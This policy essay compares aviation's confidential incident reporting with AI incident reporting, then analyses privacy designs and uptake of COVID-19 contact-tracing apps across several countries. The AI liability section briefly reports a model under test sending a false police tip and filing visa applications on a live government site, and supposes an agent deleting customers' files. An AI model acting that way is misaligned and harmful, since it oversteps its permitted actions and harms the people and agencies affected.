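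The FAA may not use reports made to NASA, or information derived from them, to penalise anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if they can prove they reported the violation to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

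A pilot who strays into restricted airspace by mistake and files a report that week will normally avoid a penalty, but one who enters deliberately will not. Reporting is voluntary, but the FAA gives pilots a strong selfish reason to do it, and AOPA notes that they often file to get the penalty waived.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. They say it has received more than two million reports and revealed safety information that was unavailable elsewhere. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Nobody knows how many unsafe events go unreported, so the number of reports does not show what share of events ASRS captures.

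### Candour and liability in AI

A candid incident report can seriously harm an AI company in court. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that such a report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff suing the company for negligence needs to establish much the same facts.

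Suppose a report records that engineers noticed on March 3 that an AI agent sometimes deleted customers' files, but postponed the fix until April. A customer who lost files on March 20 could use the report to show that the company knew of the danger and left the agent running. A regulator or prosecutor could use the same dates. Each would have a harder case if the engineers had written less down.

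Disclosure can bring criticism even without a lawsuit. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, notified the police in early October and disclosed the episode. The police criticised the delay. A company that kept quiet might have avoided that criticism.

Fear of liability also affects what companies investigate. Trout and colleagues write that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that companies then bury the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They cite evidence from cyber insurance. Wei and Heim note that companies that expect litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records. A legal duty to report does little if nobody has written the analysis. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that asks AI developers for tamper-resistant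 logs, root-cause analyses and after-action reports. A cautious lawyer might advise against creating some of those records.

Legal protection might ease the problem. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if opponents in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports through legal discovery. Surveys are weak evidence of what people will do, as the gap between intended and actual app use showed, but it is plausible that protection would increase reporting.

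The most defensible version protects the report without hiding the underlying facts. The FAA can still act on a violation it learns about from someone other than NASA. Similarly, a law could keep an AI incident report out of court while leaving an injured customer free to demand the logs and question the engineers. The customer would still lose the frank internal account, which is often the clearest evidence available.

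Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and some incidents are easy to recognise. Another Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Leaving the company's name out of that report would have done little to hide its identity from the State Department.

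### Voluntary reporting beside a legal duty

Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, which says that reporting to NASA does not remove any other duty to report. ASRS therefore supports having a protected, voluntary channel for less serious AI incidents alongside a duty to report serious ones, but not making all reporting voluntary. European aviation rules also combine voluntary and mandatory reporting.

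Supporters of voluntary reporting can accept all this and still argue that voluntary reporting should cover most incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, a duty to report only serious harm will miss most of the events from which developers could learn.

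Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal under which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could also choose to report near misses and operational failures. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends requiring companies to report near misses as well, and trialling legal safe harbours for those that report early and candidly.

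Voluntary reporting in aviation also works partly because other rules are compulsory. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA could otherwise suspend their certificates. An AI company that faces few binding rules has few penalties to avoid, and a regulator's promise of leniency would not stop a customer from suing.

NASA (2021) has presented ASRS as a model for other fields. But when the Federal Railroad Administration created a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The railway system needed companies to sign up, whereas pilots can report to ASRS whether or not their airline takes part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much more willing to join, given how fiercely they compete and how little they already disclose about their models. AI also has almost no labour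 unions, which help the FAA run some of its other voluntary programmes. An AI scheme that, like ASRS, accepted reports directly from individuals would not need their employers to join.

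## The case for changing the design: useful warnings without a central record

Supporters of compulsory and of voluntary apps mostly take the system's design as given and argue about who should have to join. A third group, many of them cryptographers and engineers, would change the design. They think privacy and effectiveness conflict partly because many systems collect far more data than a warning requires. To warn its owner, a phone only needs to determine that it was near an infected person's phone for long enough, so no authority has to know who the two people were.

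### Matching on the phone

Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, set out a protocol, DP-3T, that works on this principle. The simplest of its three versions has five steps:

1. The phone generates a random secret number, the seed. Each day it replaces the seed with a scrambled version of the previous day's: SK(t+1) = H(SK(t)). H is a one-way function, so anyone who has today's seed can calculate tomorrow's but not yesterday's.
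2. From the day's seed the phone derives a list of short codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it uses 96 a day. Without the seed, nobody can tell that two codes came from the same phone.
3. Nearby phones store each code they receive, with the signal strength and the day, and delete it after 14 days.
4. If a user tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload. The user can then send a server the seed for the first day they were contagious. The phone switches to a new random seed, so that nobody can use the old one to follow the patient afterwards.
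5. Every phone regularly downloads the new seeds, rebuilds the patients' codes and looks for them in its own store. If it finds any, it estimates the exposure from signal strength and duration, and warns its owner if the risk is high.

Suppose a woman becomes contagious on March 3, sits beside a man on a bus on March 4 and tests positive on March 6. Her phone uploads the seed for March 3. His phone uses it to calculate the March 4 seed, rebuilds her 96 codes for that day, finds two that it received on the bus and warns him. The server has handled a seed and a date, 34 bytes in all, and has no record that the two people met.

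Apple and Google built a system very similar to DP-3T. According to Troncoso, Bogdanov and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Decentralized, Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, the main difference is that phones using the Apple and Google system create a fresh key every day instead of deriving it from the previous one. Another version of DP-3T would have let patients leave out hours they wanted to keep private, such as a Monday morning, but phones would have had to download more data.

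### What a central server learns

In a centralised system such as Singapore's TraceTogether, the server gives each user a permanent identifier, generates the temporary codes from it and sends them to the phone. Phones exchange and store codes as before. But a patient uploads the codes their phone *received*, which belong to other people. The server looks up the permanent identifier behind each code, works out who was at risk and warns them.

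| What the authority running the server can learn | Decentralised (DP-3T, Apple and Google) | Centralised (TraceTogether) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom an infected user was near | Nothing | Each contact's permanent identifier, with the time and length of the meeting |
| Who received a warning | Nothing, unless the person gets in touch | Everyone the server warned |
| Whether those contacts later reported an infection | Nothing | Yes, by following their identifiers |
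| Whose phone sent a code picked up by a Bluetooth receiver | Only whether the sender later reported an infection, and which other codes that person sent while contagious | The identifier of any user, infected or not |

As more patients upload their lists, the server can combine them into a map of who meets whom, including people who never caught the virus. The identifiers are pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues warn that people in such maps are easy to re-identify by comparing the maps with other data about relationships. In DESIRE, a proposed hybrid, phones generate the identifiers while a server estimates the risk, though the DP-3T team thought its protections would be hard to achieve in practice.

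The decentralised design has its own privacy risk, because it can reveal who has been infected. Tang (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing*, objects that DP-3T favours the privacy of the contact over that of the infected person. A shopkeeper with a Bluetooth receiver and a camera at the door could store customers' codes and later check them against the published seeds to see which customers had been infected. A centralised system makes this harder because it never publishes patients' codes, although someone who met only one person before a warning can still guess who triggered it.

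The upload is also a weak point, because anyone who can see a phone connect to the server might infer that its owner has tested positive. Apps therefore send dummy uploads to disguise the real ones. Most apps also rely on the server's operators not to keep logs that would link an internet address to a patient's codes. Decentralisation greatly reduces the trust that users must place in the authority, but some trust is still needed.

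### The rules that came with the phones

Apple's limits on Bluetooth gave the joint system an advantage when governments chose between these designs. Two iPhones could not detect each other over ordinary Bluetooth while an app ran in the background. Masel and colleagues write that Apple could have lifted this restriction for every app, as it already had for exchanges between iPhones and Android phones. Apple lifted it only for apps that used the joint system, and those apps had to accept the companies' conditions.

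Google's *Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* (2020), dated May 4 of that year, include the following:

- Each country gets one app, published by or for a public health authority, unless it takes a regional approach or Google agrees to an exception.
- The app must let people consent before they use it, and may not interfere with their ability to uninstall it or turn off notifications.
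- It may not demand personal data in return for warnings or request access to the phone's location.
- It may serve only the response to COVID-19, and not law enforcement or "any punitive action" such as enforcing an individual's quarantine.
- The health authority may not use the service to link specific people together.

Chen and Thio describe the companies' terms as forbidding governments from requiring people to use the apps, but Google's original document does not go quite that far. It regulates the app itself and does not mention laws requiring people to install it or shops that turn away customers without it. Still, a government could hardly enforce such a law through the app, because users must be free to delete it and the government may not use it to punish anyone. Google was more explicit in its later rules for COVID Cards, digital records of a vaccination or test, which said that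 using the feature inside one of these apps "cannot be mandatory."

Apple published its own legal addendum, according to iDrop News' *Health Organizations Will Have to Agree to These Strict Rules*. Apple and Google also issued joint rules, which Android Authority summarised as requiring official supervision, a single purpose and user consent. In May 2020 Google told Canada's Parliament that it had to make sure an app respected its terms before rollout (openparliament.ca, 2020).

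The UK tried to build a centralised app without Apple and Google's help, could not solve the technical problems, and gave up in favour of a decentralised design. Germany also switched to a decentralised design. Singapore kept its own protocol and used nearby Android phones to help iPhones detect each other. India could do without Apple's help because few Indians had iPhones. France and Australia came to rely on recording visits to venues instead.

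Even governments that accepted the terms had limited control. The first version of the system could not add up a person's exposure over a day, so the Swiss app had to query it repeatedly, which delayed some warnings by up to eight hours. When the British health service tried to let patients upload the list of venues they had visited, Apple and Google rejected the update, although patients could still read the same list to a contact tracer over the phone. Masel and colleagues suggest that the companies had a commercial reason to be cautious, because a privacy scandal would have damaged their brands while a more effective app would have benefited them little.

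### What the missing data might have done

White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Privacy versus Public Health*, argue that the decentralised design made the apps too slow. Most apps sent warnings only after a positive test, by which time contacts might already be infectious. An app could save days by letting people report symptoms as soon as they felt ill, but many would only have a cold, and some might lie.

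They think a central record could help sort true reports from false ones. The server would track the contacts of each person who made a report. If several of them later reported symptoms, the first report was probably genuine. If none did, it was probably a false alarm, and the server could release the contacts from quarantine. A decentralised server can't do this because it has no record of who the contacts were.

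This would be slower and less reliable than it sounds. Suppose a patient has 12 contacts who use the app, and each has a 6% chance of catching the virus and reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.94 to the power of 12, or 48%, so the server would wrongly classify nearly half of such genuine cases as false alarms. The figures are invented, but the problem would remain wherever most patients infect few of the people they meet. White and van Basshuysen (2021), in *Without a trace*, also acknowledge that nobody had used such a system. France's centralised app, like the others, required a positive test.

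White and van Basshuysen also dispute the claim by DP-3T's supporters that it is private by design and so needs no further safeguards. They argue that an attack could expose patients, and that any technically skilled user could carry one out. A breach of a central database might be worse, but they consider it much less likely and think that laws, courts and audits could guard against it. They seem to underestimate the risk of a central database. They treat misuse mainly as the work of hackers or a malicious authority, but in Singapore the police obtained contact-tracing data through legal powers.

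Seto and colleagues raise a different problem. A health authority may be unable to tell whether a privacy-first app works. It can count downloads and the users who report an infection, but it may not know how many people received a warning, how many took a test because of it, or how many had already deleted the app. Without those figures, it is hard to improve the app or persuade more people to install it. Users also learned too little to judge their risk. Warnings did not give the time or place of the exposure, so users couldn't work out whether they had been wearing a mask.

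### The designers' reply

The DP-3T team left out much of this data deliberately. In their white paper, they wrote that the system does not try to locate hotspots or supply data for research. They argued that an emergency was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with new scientific data collection, and that Bluetooth records could not show who had infected whom. Two years later, Troncoso and colleagues noted that researchers had used data from outside the apps to show that they were effective in at least three countries. But they conceded that strong privacy had prevented the immediate collection of statistics, and recommended that future apps include privacy-preserving ways to measure effectiveness from the start.

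Masel and colleagues go further, and call the supposed trade-off between privacy and effectiveness misleading. One of them, James Petrie, proposed a small change that would have let the Apple and Google system find clusters:

1. A user receives a warning and later tests positive. Their phone already holds the key that triggered the warning.
2. If the user agrees, the phone uploads that key to the server.
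3. The server now has evidence that the person behind the key passed on the virus. It marks the key as more infectious, and phones send stronger warnings to people who were near that person, including some whose contact was too brief to trigger a warning before.
4. If both people also choose to identify themselves, contact tracers can interview them and find out where the infection happened.

The server would learn about a link only after an infection, and only from someone who had agreed to share it. Apple rejected the change as a threat to privacy. Masel and colleagues reply that Apple's decision restricted users' autonomy, because it stopped people who wanted to help the health authority from doing so.

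Their answer to the problem of speed is that an app could send warnings based on symptoms alone if it told recipients that the report was unconfirmed and asked them to take care rather than quarantine. False alarms would then do much less harm, and the server would not need to identify them. Apple rejected CoEpi, an app that tried to use symptom reports, even after a county health department in Washington State endorsed it.

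This is a good reply to the claim that finding clusters requires a central record of everyone's contacts. It is weaker as evidence about effectiveness, because Petrie's change was never used either, so both sides are comparing the existing app with a hypothetical better one. Petrie and Masel also hold shares in a company that distributed an exposure notification app. Still, their account makes it hard to blame decentralisation for everything the apps lacked, because some of the missing functions were technically possible but the companies did not allow them.

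### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version of this idea. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can learn what, when, and how they can use it. For example, a secret ballot reveals the total but not how anyone voted. A sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no explosives without revealing its contents.

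They trace the usual dilemmas to three problems. Someone who hands over a copy of their data loses control of it. Useful facts come bundled with others, as when a customer proves their age with a driving licence that also shows their address. An overseer appointed to prevent misuse becomes another party who can misuse the data.

Their framework has five components, which can be applied to exposure notification:

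| Component | Meaning | In the Apple and Google system |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process data without seeing it | Contact records stay on the phone, which does the matching |
| Output privacy | The recipient of an answer cannot work back to the data behind it | Mostly achieved, but someone who met only one person can guess who was infected |
| Input verification | The recipient can trust where the data came from | The health authority authorises uploads after a positive test |
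| Output verification | Someone can check that the calculation was done correctly | Limited, because part of the calculation runs inside the phone's operating system |
| Flow governance | The parties concerned control how the rules can change | Weak, because Apple and Google could overrule health authorities |

The last row explains much of the argument over Petrie's proposal. The system protected data well, but users and health authorities had little say over what it could do.

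Some tools in this field could let an authority get answers to narrow questions from data it never sees. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations each hold part of the encrypted data and can calculate an agreed answer only by working together. A health authority, a hospital and a privacy regulator might jointly count how many of a patient's contacts later fell ill, the number White and van Basshuysen want, without any of them seeing names. A similar system for AI could check a customer's logs for signs of an attack and send the provider only the alert. Anthropic's plan to let business customers hold their own logs changes who stores them but does not by itself limit which queries the provider can run on them.

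Trask and colleagues acknowledge that no technique fully solves the copying problem. They also note that computing on encrypted data can be slow or need a lot of communication between the parties, and that in 2020 the field still lacked software for general use. These limits mattered during the pandemic, when apps had to run on ordinary phones within months. The tools also don't ensure that data is used for a good purpose, since a company could use perfectly encrypted data to manipulate its customers.

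Rules set in advance work well when people know which questions they will need to ask, but people investigating something new may not. Early in a pandemic, scientists may not know how long patients stay infectious, and the first engineers to encounter a new kind of AI failure may not know which part of the log matters. A system that allows only approved questions therefore needs a quick and accountable way to approve new ones.

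### Whether privacy attracts users

A decentralised app gives up some useful detail, but its supporters expect better privacy to attract enough extra volunteers to make up for the loss.

A decentralised app may not need many more users to be as useful as a centralised one. In a hypothetical case, a centralised app would attract 20% of the population, and a decentralised one is 30% less useful at the same uptake. If usefulness rises with the square of uptake, as the number of recorded contacts does under random mixing, the decentralised app needs about 24% uptake to match the centralised one. If usefulness rises in proportion to uptake, as deaths prevented did in the Oxford simulations, it needs about 29%.

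But it isn't clear that privacy attracts even that many people. *Data Management and Privacy Policy of COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps* (Bardus, Al Daccache and colleagues, 2022) examined 154 apps and found that those requesting riskier permissions had slightly lower ratings in Google's app store. The correlation was −0.20, so permissions accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Ratings also tend to come from people who have already installed an app, so they are weak evidence about people who chose not to.

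In the surveys that Masel and colleagues cite, 20% to 25% of respondents gave privacy as a reason for not installing an app. But a study that followed people over time found that privacy concerns had no causal effect on acceptance, and that trust in government predicted adoption better than privacy concerns did. In Australia, 62% of people said they always checked in at venues, on paper or by phone, although this gave the authorities their contact details. Venues enforced check-ins, so people weren't choosing freely, but check-ins were also easy to understand.

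DP-3T is not easy to understand, which may be the main weakness in the prediction. Troncoso and colleagues were surprised that people still worried about privacy despite the team's efforts to minimise the data. They concluded that only experts understood the protections, and that most users found it hard to believe an app would not collect their data when nearly every other app on their phone did. Some people may also worry more about other users learning about them than about the government doing so. In a survey that White and van Basshuysen cite, respondents were more worried by the decentralised design's leaks to other users, and more willing to install a centralised app.

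The design protects against repurposing even if none of these people are persuaded. Police could still search individual suspects' phones, but they could not obtain a central record of everyone's contacts, because the server never had one.

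## Whether compulsion raised uptake: the record by country

Better privacy did not clearly attract many more users, and some governments turned to rules instead. The best evidence on whether rules worked comes from countries that changed them partway through the pandemic. In Singapore, uptake rose from 45% to over 70% in the two months after the government announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter most busy places. New Zealand adopted a record-keeping rule the same week a serious outbreak began, so its effect is much harder to isolate. India required many workers to install its app and still had fewer downloads per head than most European countries with voluntary apps.

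### Downloads and active use

Download counts can overstate uptake considerably. Kahnbach and colleagues counted 20.4 million downloads in England and Wales, or 36% of the population, compared with the 28% who used the app regularly. The gap was wider in New Zealand. The University of Auckland's *Lessons from our Covid tracing app* (2021) reports that about 2.8 million people, roughly 55% of the population, had registered by May 2021, while 1.35 million devices, or about 26%, were exchanging Bluetooth signals.

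A running total of downloads also never falls, so it can't show how many people stopped using an app. In *Privacy fears stop us using COVID contact tracing apps*, Davies describes how users in England and Wales reportedly switched off notifications or Bluetooth in July 2021, when the app sent almost 700,000 alerts in a week. The download count would still have included them.

Some of the figures are doubtful. Seto and colleagues list 1.4% for Germany in July 2020, or little more than a million people. Yet *Tracking a tracing app*, an account by researchers who studied the German app, reports many millions of downloads within two weeks of its launch in June. Differences of a few percentage points between countries therefore mean very little. Changes within one country are more informative, at least where the same body counted uptake in the same way throughout.

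### Singapore's entry rule

Singapore launched TraceTogether as a voluntary app in March 2020 and tightened the rules in stages:

- June 5, 2020: The app had 1.5 million downloads. The minister in charge, Balakrishnan (2020), in *TraceTogether Programme (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, told parliament that the government would not make it compulsory for the time being, because it worked poorly on iPhones.
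- September 14: Community centres began handing out free Bluetooth tokens.
- October 20: About 2.5 million people, or 45% of the population, were taking part, as Lay (2020), in *TraceTogether token & app must be used by 70% of S'pore population*, reported. The government said that the next phase of reopening would require 70%. MDDI's *Enable Further Safer Reopening With SafeEntry And TraceTogether Programme* (2020), published by Singapore's digital ministry, set out a plan to make the app or token a condition of entry to workplaces, schools, malls and restaurants by the end of the year.
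- October 29: The number of users had reached almost 3 million, according to the health ministry in MOH's *TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2020).
- December 21: It passed 3.8 million, or 70% of residents. MDDI's *TraceTogether Adoption Surpasses 70%* (2020) explains that the government had postponed the general entry rule until everyone had had a chance to collect a token.
- April 30, 2021: Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration (PQ Reply by Minister Vivian Balakrishnan)*, gave a total of 4.92 million. That was 92% of people over six, or about 90% of the whole population.
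- May 17, 2021: The general rule finally took effect, as MOH's *Contact tracing for persons who opt out of TraceTogether* sets out.

The programme gained about a million users in the four and a half months before the October announcement and 1.3 million in the two months after it, roughly three times the pace. Nearly half a million joined in the first nine days. Tokens had already been available for five weeks by then, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the announcement itself increased uptake. Most people joined before the general rule applied to them, although the government had been testing the same requirement at selected events since August and extended it to cinemas and large religious services in the autumn.

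Free tokens probably mattered just as much. Between October 29 and December 21, the number of tokens collected rose from 562,000 to 1.75 million. That increase is larger than the increase in users over the same weeks because some people who collected a token already had the app. Demand so exceeded supply that the government told people not to rush. People without a suitable phone needed a token to obey the entry rule, but many of them might never have collected one if the rule hadn't existed. The 70% target gave everyone another reason to join. Because all of this happened within a few months, nobody can say how much each contributed.

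For the hospital survey in *Determinants of the acceptance and adoption of a digital contact tracing tool* (2022), Huang, Guo and colleagues interviewed 3,943 patients and visitors at two outpatient clinics, with different people in each period. From July to October 2020, 68% were willing to use TraceTogether but only 38% did. In November and December, 83% were willing and 64% used it. By January and February 2021, 86% were willing and 85% used it. The gap between willingness and use had shrunk from 30 percentage points to one, which suggests that inertia had kept many willing people from using it earlier. But inertia doesn't explain the whole increase. Willingness also rose, and about half of those interviewed had reservations about the data the programme collected, though some of them evidently used it anyway.

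Very few people formally left the TraceTogether programme. By the end of April 2021, 1,155 had asked to be removed. Teo (2022), in *Requests to deregister from TraceTogether programme (PQ Reply by Minister Josephine Teo)*, put the total from January 2021 to April 2022 at about 5,900, even though news of police access to the data had caused a public outcry at the start of that period. These figures are a poor measure of contentment, because after May 2021 people who left lost easy access to malls and restaurants, and those who disliked the programme could instead carry the token only when they went shopping.

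Singapore's rate of uploading contact records was much less exceptional than its uptake. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) covers 466,849 cases between August 2021 and February 2022. Of these patients, 93.3% had a registered app or token, but only 52.2% of those with one uploaded their contact records, so records were available for 49% of all cases. The health ministry had legal access to patients' data, but in this period officials strongly encouraged uploads without requiring them. The 52% is slightly higher than in Belgium, where the app was voluntary and 43% of infected users notified their contacts. Users who had joined because of Singapore's entry rule therefore don't seem to have been much less cooperative, though the comparison favours Singapore because officials phoned some patients to encourage them to upload.

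### Compulsory record-keeping in New Zealand

New Zealand's app relied mainly on visitors scanning a poster at the door. Businesses had to display the poster from August 2020, but visitors did not have to scan it. According to the New Zealand Cabinet minute *Mandatory Face Coverings and Record Keeping for Contact Tracing Purposes* (August 16, 2021), ministers noted that low use of the app was slowing warnings. They agreed to make record-keeping compulsory at cafés, bars, gyms, hairdressers, libraries, religious services and similar places.

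The rule was milder than Singapore's. It put the duty on venue operators, who had to take reasonable steps to ensure that visitors either scanned the poster or wrote down their details. Police and workplace inspectors would act only on complaints. RNZ's *Covid-19* (2021) reported fines of $300 to $1,000 for businesses. Because visitors could comply on paper, the rule could improve record-keeping without raising the app's uptake.

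Scanning increased. Chambers, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Population and contact tracer uptake of New Zealand's QR-code-based digital contact tracing*, report a peak in December 2021 of almost 4 million scans a day from about 1.45 million devices, equivalent to 28% of the population. When scanning was voluntary, an earlier high in September 2020 was 2.5 million scans from almost a million phones. The rule's effect is hard to measure because the country's Delta outbreak began on August 17, 2021, the day after the Cabinet decision. Scans had jumped after every previous outbreak without any such rule, so much of this rise would probably have happened anyway.

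Scanning was already declining significantly before the government lifted the requirement to scan in March 2022, according to *Why you should keep your contact tracing app* (Chen, 2022). Officials had scaled back contact tracing and stopped publishing the places infected people had visited, so a scan no longer led to a warning.

Chen had been more hopeful about the rule when the government announced it. In Science Media Centre's *Mandatory scanning and record keeping*, he called compulsory record-keeping the strongest driver of participation and noted that New Zealanders had responded even to unenforced rules on masks. He may well be right as long as people believe the record is useful, but by early 2022 New Zealanders had good reason to doubt that it was.

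Counts of active devices miss people who have the app but don't scan that day. Chambers and colleagues therefore estimated public uptake from patients interviewed by a call centre whose staff followed a script and asked nearly everyone for their records. Their estimate was 45%, the share of these patients who received a code for uploading their records. It is based on people infected during the Delta and Omicron waves, when the rule was in force, and there is no equivalent figure from before the rule.

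### India's softened order

India's Aarogya Setu app had 100 million downloads in May 2020, equal to about 8% of the population, according to Global Government Forum's *Civil servants raise concerns over COVID app takeup rates* (2020). Office workers and train passengers already had to install it, but later that month the government softened the workplace order, asking employers to make their best efforts to have employees with compatible phones install the app.

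Downloads kept rising. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*, give 13% for April 2021, and Chen and Thio give a range of 15% to 25% for the preceding winter. The continued rise does not rule out an effect from the original order. People who had installed the app under the order stayed in the total even if they deleted it the next day, and some employers may have kept insisting on it. No order could make people without smartphones install the app.

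### The ten programmes side by side

The ten programmes differ in their rules and in how researchers counted their users. Chen and Thio collected their ranges between December 2020 and February 2021, mostly from downloads. The figures from Kahnbach and colleagues, published in June 2021, are all downloads as a share of the population.

| Country and app | Degree of compulsion | Uptake | What followed a change in the rule | Figures from |
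|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar, Ehteraz | Legal duty | 85–95% (winter 2020–21) | No figure from before the duty | Chen and Thio |
| China, health code | Condition of access | 64%, downloads (April 2020); 75–85% (winter 2020–21) | No figure from before the condition | Seto and colleagues; Chen and Thio |
| Singapore, TraceTogether | Opt-in, then condition of access | 45% of the population (October 2020); 92% of people over six (April 2021) | Growth about three times as fast after the announcement | Lay; Balakrishnan |
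| India, Aarogya Setu | Required for many workers and for train travel; workplace order softened in May 2020 | 8%, downloads (May 2020); 13% (April 2021) | Slow growth continued after the softening | Global Government Forum; Kozyreva and colleagues |
| New Zealand, NZ COVID Tracer | Opt-in; from September 2021 venues had to keep records, by app or on paper | 55% registered, 26% on Bluetooth (May 2021); 28% scanning (December 2021) | Scanning rose, but during an outbreak | University of Auckland; Chambers and colleagues |
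| Australia, COVIDSafe | Opt-in; states separately required check-in at venues | 22% (July 2020); 25–35% (winter 2020–21) | No change for the app | Seto and colleagues; Chen and Thio |
| England and Wales, NHS COVID-19 | Opt-in | 36%, downloads; 28%, regular users | No change | Kahnbach and colleagues; Wymant and colleagues |
| Switzerland, SwissCovid | Opt-in | 33%, downloads | No change | Kahnbach and colleagues |
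| Germany, Corona-Warn-App | Opt-in | 29%, downloads | No change | Kahnbach and colleagues |
| France, TousAntiCovid | Opt-in | 17%, downloads | No change | Kahnbach and colleagues |

Taking the middle of each range that Chen and Thio list, uptake averages 65% across the four programmes with some form of compulsion and 32% across the eleven voluntary ones. But four countries are a very small sample, and one of them, India, reached only 20%, which is lower than most of the voluntary programmes. Uptake also varied widely among voluntary programmes. Downloads of the European apps that Kahnbach and colleagues studied ranged from 2% of the population in Croatia to 51% in Finland, and differences in compulsion cannot explain that range. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), a review of 34 countries, concluded that it was unclear how different policies had affected uptake.

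Trust is a poor explanation of Singapore's 25-point rise in two months, although it is the explanation people most often offer for the country's success. A population's trust in its government rarely changes that fast, and the news about police access would, if anything, have lowered it. Trust may explain why Singapore started from a better position than France. Kozyreva and colleagues found that trust in the app's security and belief in its effectiveness were important for adoption in Germany, and Huang and colleagues found something similar in Singapore.

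An outbreak explains much of New Zealand's record, but Singapore's big rise in uptake came while the government was preparing to relax restrictions. The effect of compulsion is harder to separate from that of the app's usefulness at entrances. Chow and colleagues attribute Singapore's high uptake partly to people using TraceTogether to show their vaccination status when entering places. That may have kept people carrying the app or token in late 2021, but it can't be why most of them joined, since 92% of those over six had done so before the general entry rule began.

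Better apps might also have attracted more volunteers. Kahnbach and colleagues rated 21 European apps for quality and found that higher-rated apps tended to have more downloads (a correlation of 0.35). They estimated that an app with the top quality score would reach about 44% of the population, against an actual average of 23%. This is a rough guess, because the sample was small and the analysis did not control for differences between countries. Even if it is right, the best voluntary app would only have matched the level Singapore had reached before it announced the entry rule.

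### Payments, messages and enforcement

Experiments can separate causes that arrived together in Singapore. In Germany, Simon Munzert and colleagues recruited people whose phones already had software that recorded which apps they used. This let the researchers observe use directly instead of relying on what people said, although a technical fault at first prevented them from capturing any iPhone data. They randomly assigned some participants to receive videos that explained the app or encouraged them to install it. In a second experiment, they offered a random group €1, €2 or €5 to install it. According to the Hertie School's *How effective is Germany's COVID-19 contact tracing app*, the videos had very little effect on downloads, while the payment offers raised use by 17 percentage points.

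The comparison group in the second experiment received neither money nor a request, so the 17 points include any effect of a simple request. Members of a paid survey panel may also be unusually willing to do small tasks for small sums. Still, people who strongly objected to the app would be unlikely to install it for €5. The result suggests that a large group of Germans were close to indifferent, and that the government could have persuaded some of them to install the app without requiring it.

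Making the app opt-out might have reached the same people even more easily, but no country tried it. Altmann and colleagues (2020) asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States about a hypothetical app that they would either install themselves or find already installed on their phones. Support was high under both arrangements. But intentions are a particularly weak guide here, because a default mainly affects people who never form an intention or never act on one.

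There is some evidence that enforcement reduces support. Near the end of the first lockdown, Katrin Schmelz (2021) asked 4,799 people in Germany how far they agreed with various measures if voluntary and if enforced. A substantial share were less supportive when the measure was enforced. This reaction was common for a tracing app and rare for masks, and people who trusted the government were less likely to show it. Kozyreva and colleagues found that only 29% to 30% of Germans wanted the Corona-Warn-App to be mandatory.

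Singapore seems to show the opposite, since willingness rose from 68% to 86% as the entry rule approached. The two findings are compatible if trust was higher in Singapore, or if people who resent a rule in a survey get used to it once everyone around them complies. Huang and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept and use TraceTogether if they thought many others did. Schmelz measured attitudes to a rule that Germany never introduced. If Germany had introduced one, it might have met more resistance than Singapore did, or most of the resistance might have faded.

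### Who stayed outside

High uptake is less useful if the people most likely to catch or spread the virus don't use the app. Munzert and colleagues found that people at higher risk of severe illness used Germany's voluntary app more at first, but people with frequent social contacts used it less. The volunteers were to some extent people who were already being careful. Seto and colleagues point out that the Apple and Google system worked only on phones from roughly the previous five years, which could exclude poorer communities where transmission was particularly high.

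In Singapore, compulsion combined with free devices reversed a gap of this kind. Smart Nation's *Digital tools for effective contact tracing* acknowledged that the app did not cover elderly people and young children without smartphones. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* reports that in early July 2020, 8 of 34 older women in its survey used TraceTogether, compared with 24 of 40 younger men. By mid-February 2021, 93 of 99 people over 50 used it, compared with 100 of 116 younger adults. Though the samples are small, the change is too large to be due to chance. Singapore also issued a separate compatible device to more than 400,000 workers who lived in dormitories or had jobs in construction, shipyards and the process industries, according to Smart Nation's *Responding to COVID-19 with tech*.

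New Zealand's rule left a large gap between ethnic groups. Chambers and colleagues found that, during the Delta wave, Asian patients were 2.6 times as likely as Māori patients to receive a code for uploading their records, after adjusting for age, sex and which organisation handled the case. Māori and Pacific people were also over-represented among cases before and during that wave. The app therefore missed more people in groups that were catching the virus more often.

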